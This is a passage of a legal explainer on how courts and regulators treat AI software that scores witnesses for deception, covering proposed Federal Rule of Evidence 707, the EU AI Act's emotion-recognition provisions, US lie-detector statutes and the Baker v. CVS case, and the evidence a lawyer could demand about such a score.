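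### Proposed Rule 707

The Daubert factors normally apply through Federal Rule of Evidence 702, which covers expert witnesses. An expert who relies on software must show that the software is reliable. This leaves a gap when a non-expert presents the software's output. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces law professor Jeffrey Bellin's example that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was guilty.

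The same gap could let a paralegal run the deposition through a program and testify that it gave the answer about the signature a score of 62, without being able to explain how the program reached that score.

Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by requiring "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert to meet the same reliability standards as expert testimony. The federal judiciary released a draft for comment in August 2025. Most commentators thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association called the rule redundant. Others wanted to require an expert in every case.

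The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, the group of judges and lawyers responsible for the draft, decided in May 2026 not to recommend it for now. Its 2026 report sets out a revised version that applies to "artificial intelligence". A party would ordinarily have to call an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but in exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The party would also have to give its opponent advance notice.

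Under the revised draft's explanatory note, a court should usually exclude output that nobody can explain. A party could overcome this by having an expert describe the training and show that the process has a low error rate. This is a sensible compromise, since engineers may be unable to explain a network that works well. A party relying on a deception classifier would have trouble using the exception, because evidence of the error rate is missing.

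The draft rule isn't law. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee planned to consult technology experts in the autumn, but according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, officials are now "inching toward mothballing" the project. For now, a lawyer who wants to exclude a score offered without an expert witness has to rely on general rules of evidence. She can argue that the score is irrelevant, that its risk of misleading outweighs its value, or that it is really expert opinion.

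### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates "emotion recognition" systems, which it defines as those that infer people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as facial measurements. A program that infers fear from facial action units clearly qualifies. One that outputs only "deceptive" probably does too, since lying involves an intention to mislead, but a supplier might argue that a score for "mental load" describes neither an emotion nor an intention. A program that analyses only the words in a transcript doesn't qualify because it uses no biometric data.

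The Act bans software that infers emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025 (CMS, 2026). It would normally cover an employer that analyses its staff's faces during an internal investigation, but not the analysis of a witness's face in court, because the courtroom isn't the witness's workplace.

Other uses of emotion recognition are legal but "high-risk", so suppliers must manage risks, check their training data, keep records, design the system for human oversight and make it suitably accurate. Under the original Act, these duties would have applied from August 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

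The Act also lists "polygraphs and similar tools" as high-risk, but only when police, border or other public authorities use them, or when someone else does so on their behalf. A company suing its former supplier is not a public authority, so this part of the Act doesn't cover a lie detector that its lawyers use on a witness.

The emotion-recognition category has no such limit, so a face-analysis tool sold to private law firms can be high-risk. The European Commission's draft guidance supports a broad reading. According to heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms*, the guidance treats software that detects feelings through a smartwatch as high-risk, even though people buy such watches for themselves.

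Private litigants in the EU may therefore use emotion recognition on an ordinary witness, but the supplier will have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements from December 2027, and the firm using the tool will have duties of its own. The Act separately requires users of emotion recognition to inform the people exposed to it, with exceptions for some law-enforcement uses. The 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties, but the duty to inform has applied since 2 August 2026. A lawyer who secretly scored a witness's face could breach this duty even if the judge never saw the score.

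The Act has a separate high-risk category for systems that help a court interpret facts or apply the law. The category also includes similar systems used in arbitration and other alternatives to court, if the outcome has legal effects. It would probably include a deception-scoring system that a tribunal used to decide whom to believe.

The amendment could also ease the shortage of error rates by group. Researchers need data about disability and ethnicity to find out whether a system wrongly flags autistic or Black witnesses more often, but EU law strictly protects such data. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extends an exception that lets companies process this data to detect and correct bias. The exception now covers firms that use high-risk systems as well as those that supply them, but only where the processing is strictly necessary.

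Meeting these requirements would not make a score admissible, because the Act regulates the sale and use of a system, while national courts apply their own rules of evidence. The Act generally doesn't apply to an American company's deposition software if nobody uses the software or its output in the EU.

### American lie-detector laws

The main US federal law on lie detectors, the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988, stops most private employers from asking staff or applicants to take a lie-detector test, or from using the results of one. It covers polygraphs and any similar device used to give an opinion on a person's honesty. It is less clear whether this includes software that analyses webcam video, because Congress wrote the definition with machines such as voice-stress analysers in mind.

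The Massachusetts law is broader. It covers any device, mechanism or written test whose results help an examiner detect deception or verify truthfulness. Employers must also print a notice on job application forms saying that lie-detector tests are illegal.

Brendan Baker used this law to sue the pharmacy chain CVS after he applied for a job there and recorded a video interview through the company HireVue. According to his complaint, software from another company, Affectiva, analysed applicants' facial expressions, and the resulting assessment covered traits such as honesty and integrity. The interview included a question about a time he had acted with integrity. Baker argued that this amounted to a lie-detector test and that CVS had not given him the required notice.

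In February 2024 a federal judge in Boston refused to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true, so she did not decide whether the software was a lie detector. The parties settled later that year, and the question remains open.

These laws mostly don't protect witnesses, because a party to a lawsuit is not usually the witness's employer. They might apply if an employer sues a current employee and its lawyers run the deposition through software that rates honesty. The federal law bars employers from using lie-detector results as well as ordering tests. But the employee would have to persuade a court that the software counts as a lie detector.

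A supplier that says its program doesn't judge truthfulness has a better argument that lie-detector laws don't apply. But the disclaimer also makes the program's score harder to use in court, because the party offering the score would have to argue that it reveals dishonesty despite the disclaimer.

### What a lawyer could ask to see

If the other side wants to use the witness's score of 0.62 against her, a judge could consider the factors in the advisory committee's draft note. These include whether the training data are representative, whether the system has been validated in similar circumstances and independently evaluated, and whether anyone can reproduce its output. Research on deception classifiers suggests more specific requests.

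- The original recording, the measurements for every frame and the exact version of the software. Her lawyer's expert should be able to run the same clip and get 0.62. The expert could also crop the picture slightly or brighten it, since her honesty does not depend on either.
- A test on people giving evidence by video link, none of whom appeared in the training data. The supplier should explain how it knew which answers were lies. Trial verdicts are a poor answer to that question.
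- The number of honest people in the test and how many the system flagged, with separate counts for people like her in age, sex, ethnicity, language and disability. Percentages alone are not enough, because some of these groups may be very small.
- The threshold, who chose it, and whether they chose it before seeing her score.
- The scores for all of her answers and for every other witness the party analysed, including its own. A party that shows the court one bad score may be hiding many similar scores for people it wants the court to believe.
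- The results from any other program the party tried. If three independent programs each flag 29% of true answers, the chance that at least one of them flags a given true answer is 64%.
- A record of what she could see and hear. This includes the position of counsel's picture, any second screen, delays on the line and whether she used an interpreter. Her lawyer should also ask whether glasses, a medical condition or medication could have affected the measurements, and should be able to raise this with the judge in private.
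- The supplier's contract, manual and advertising. If they state that the program does not determine truthfulness, her lawyer can read that sentence to the court.
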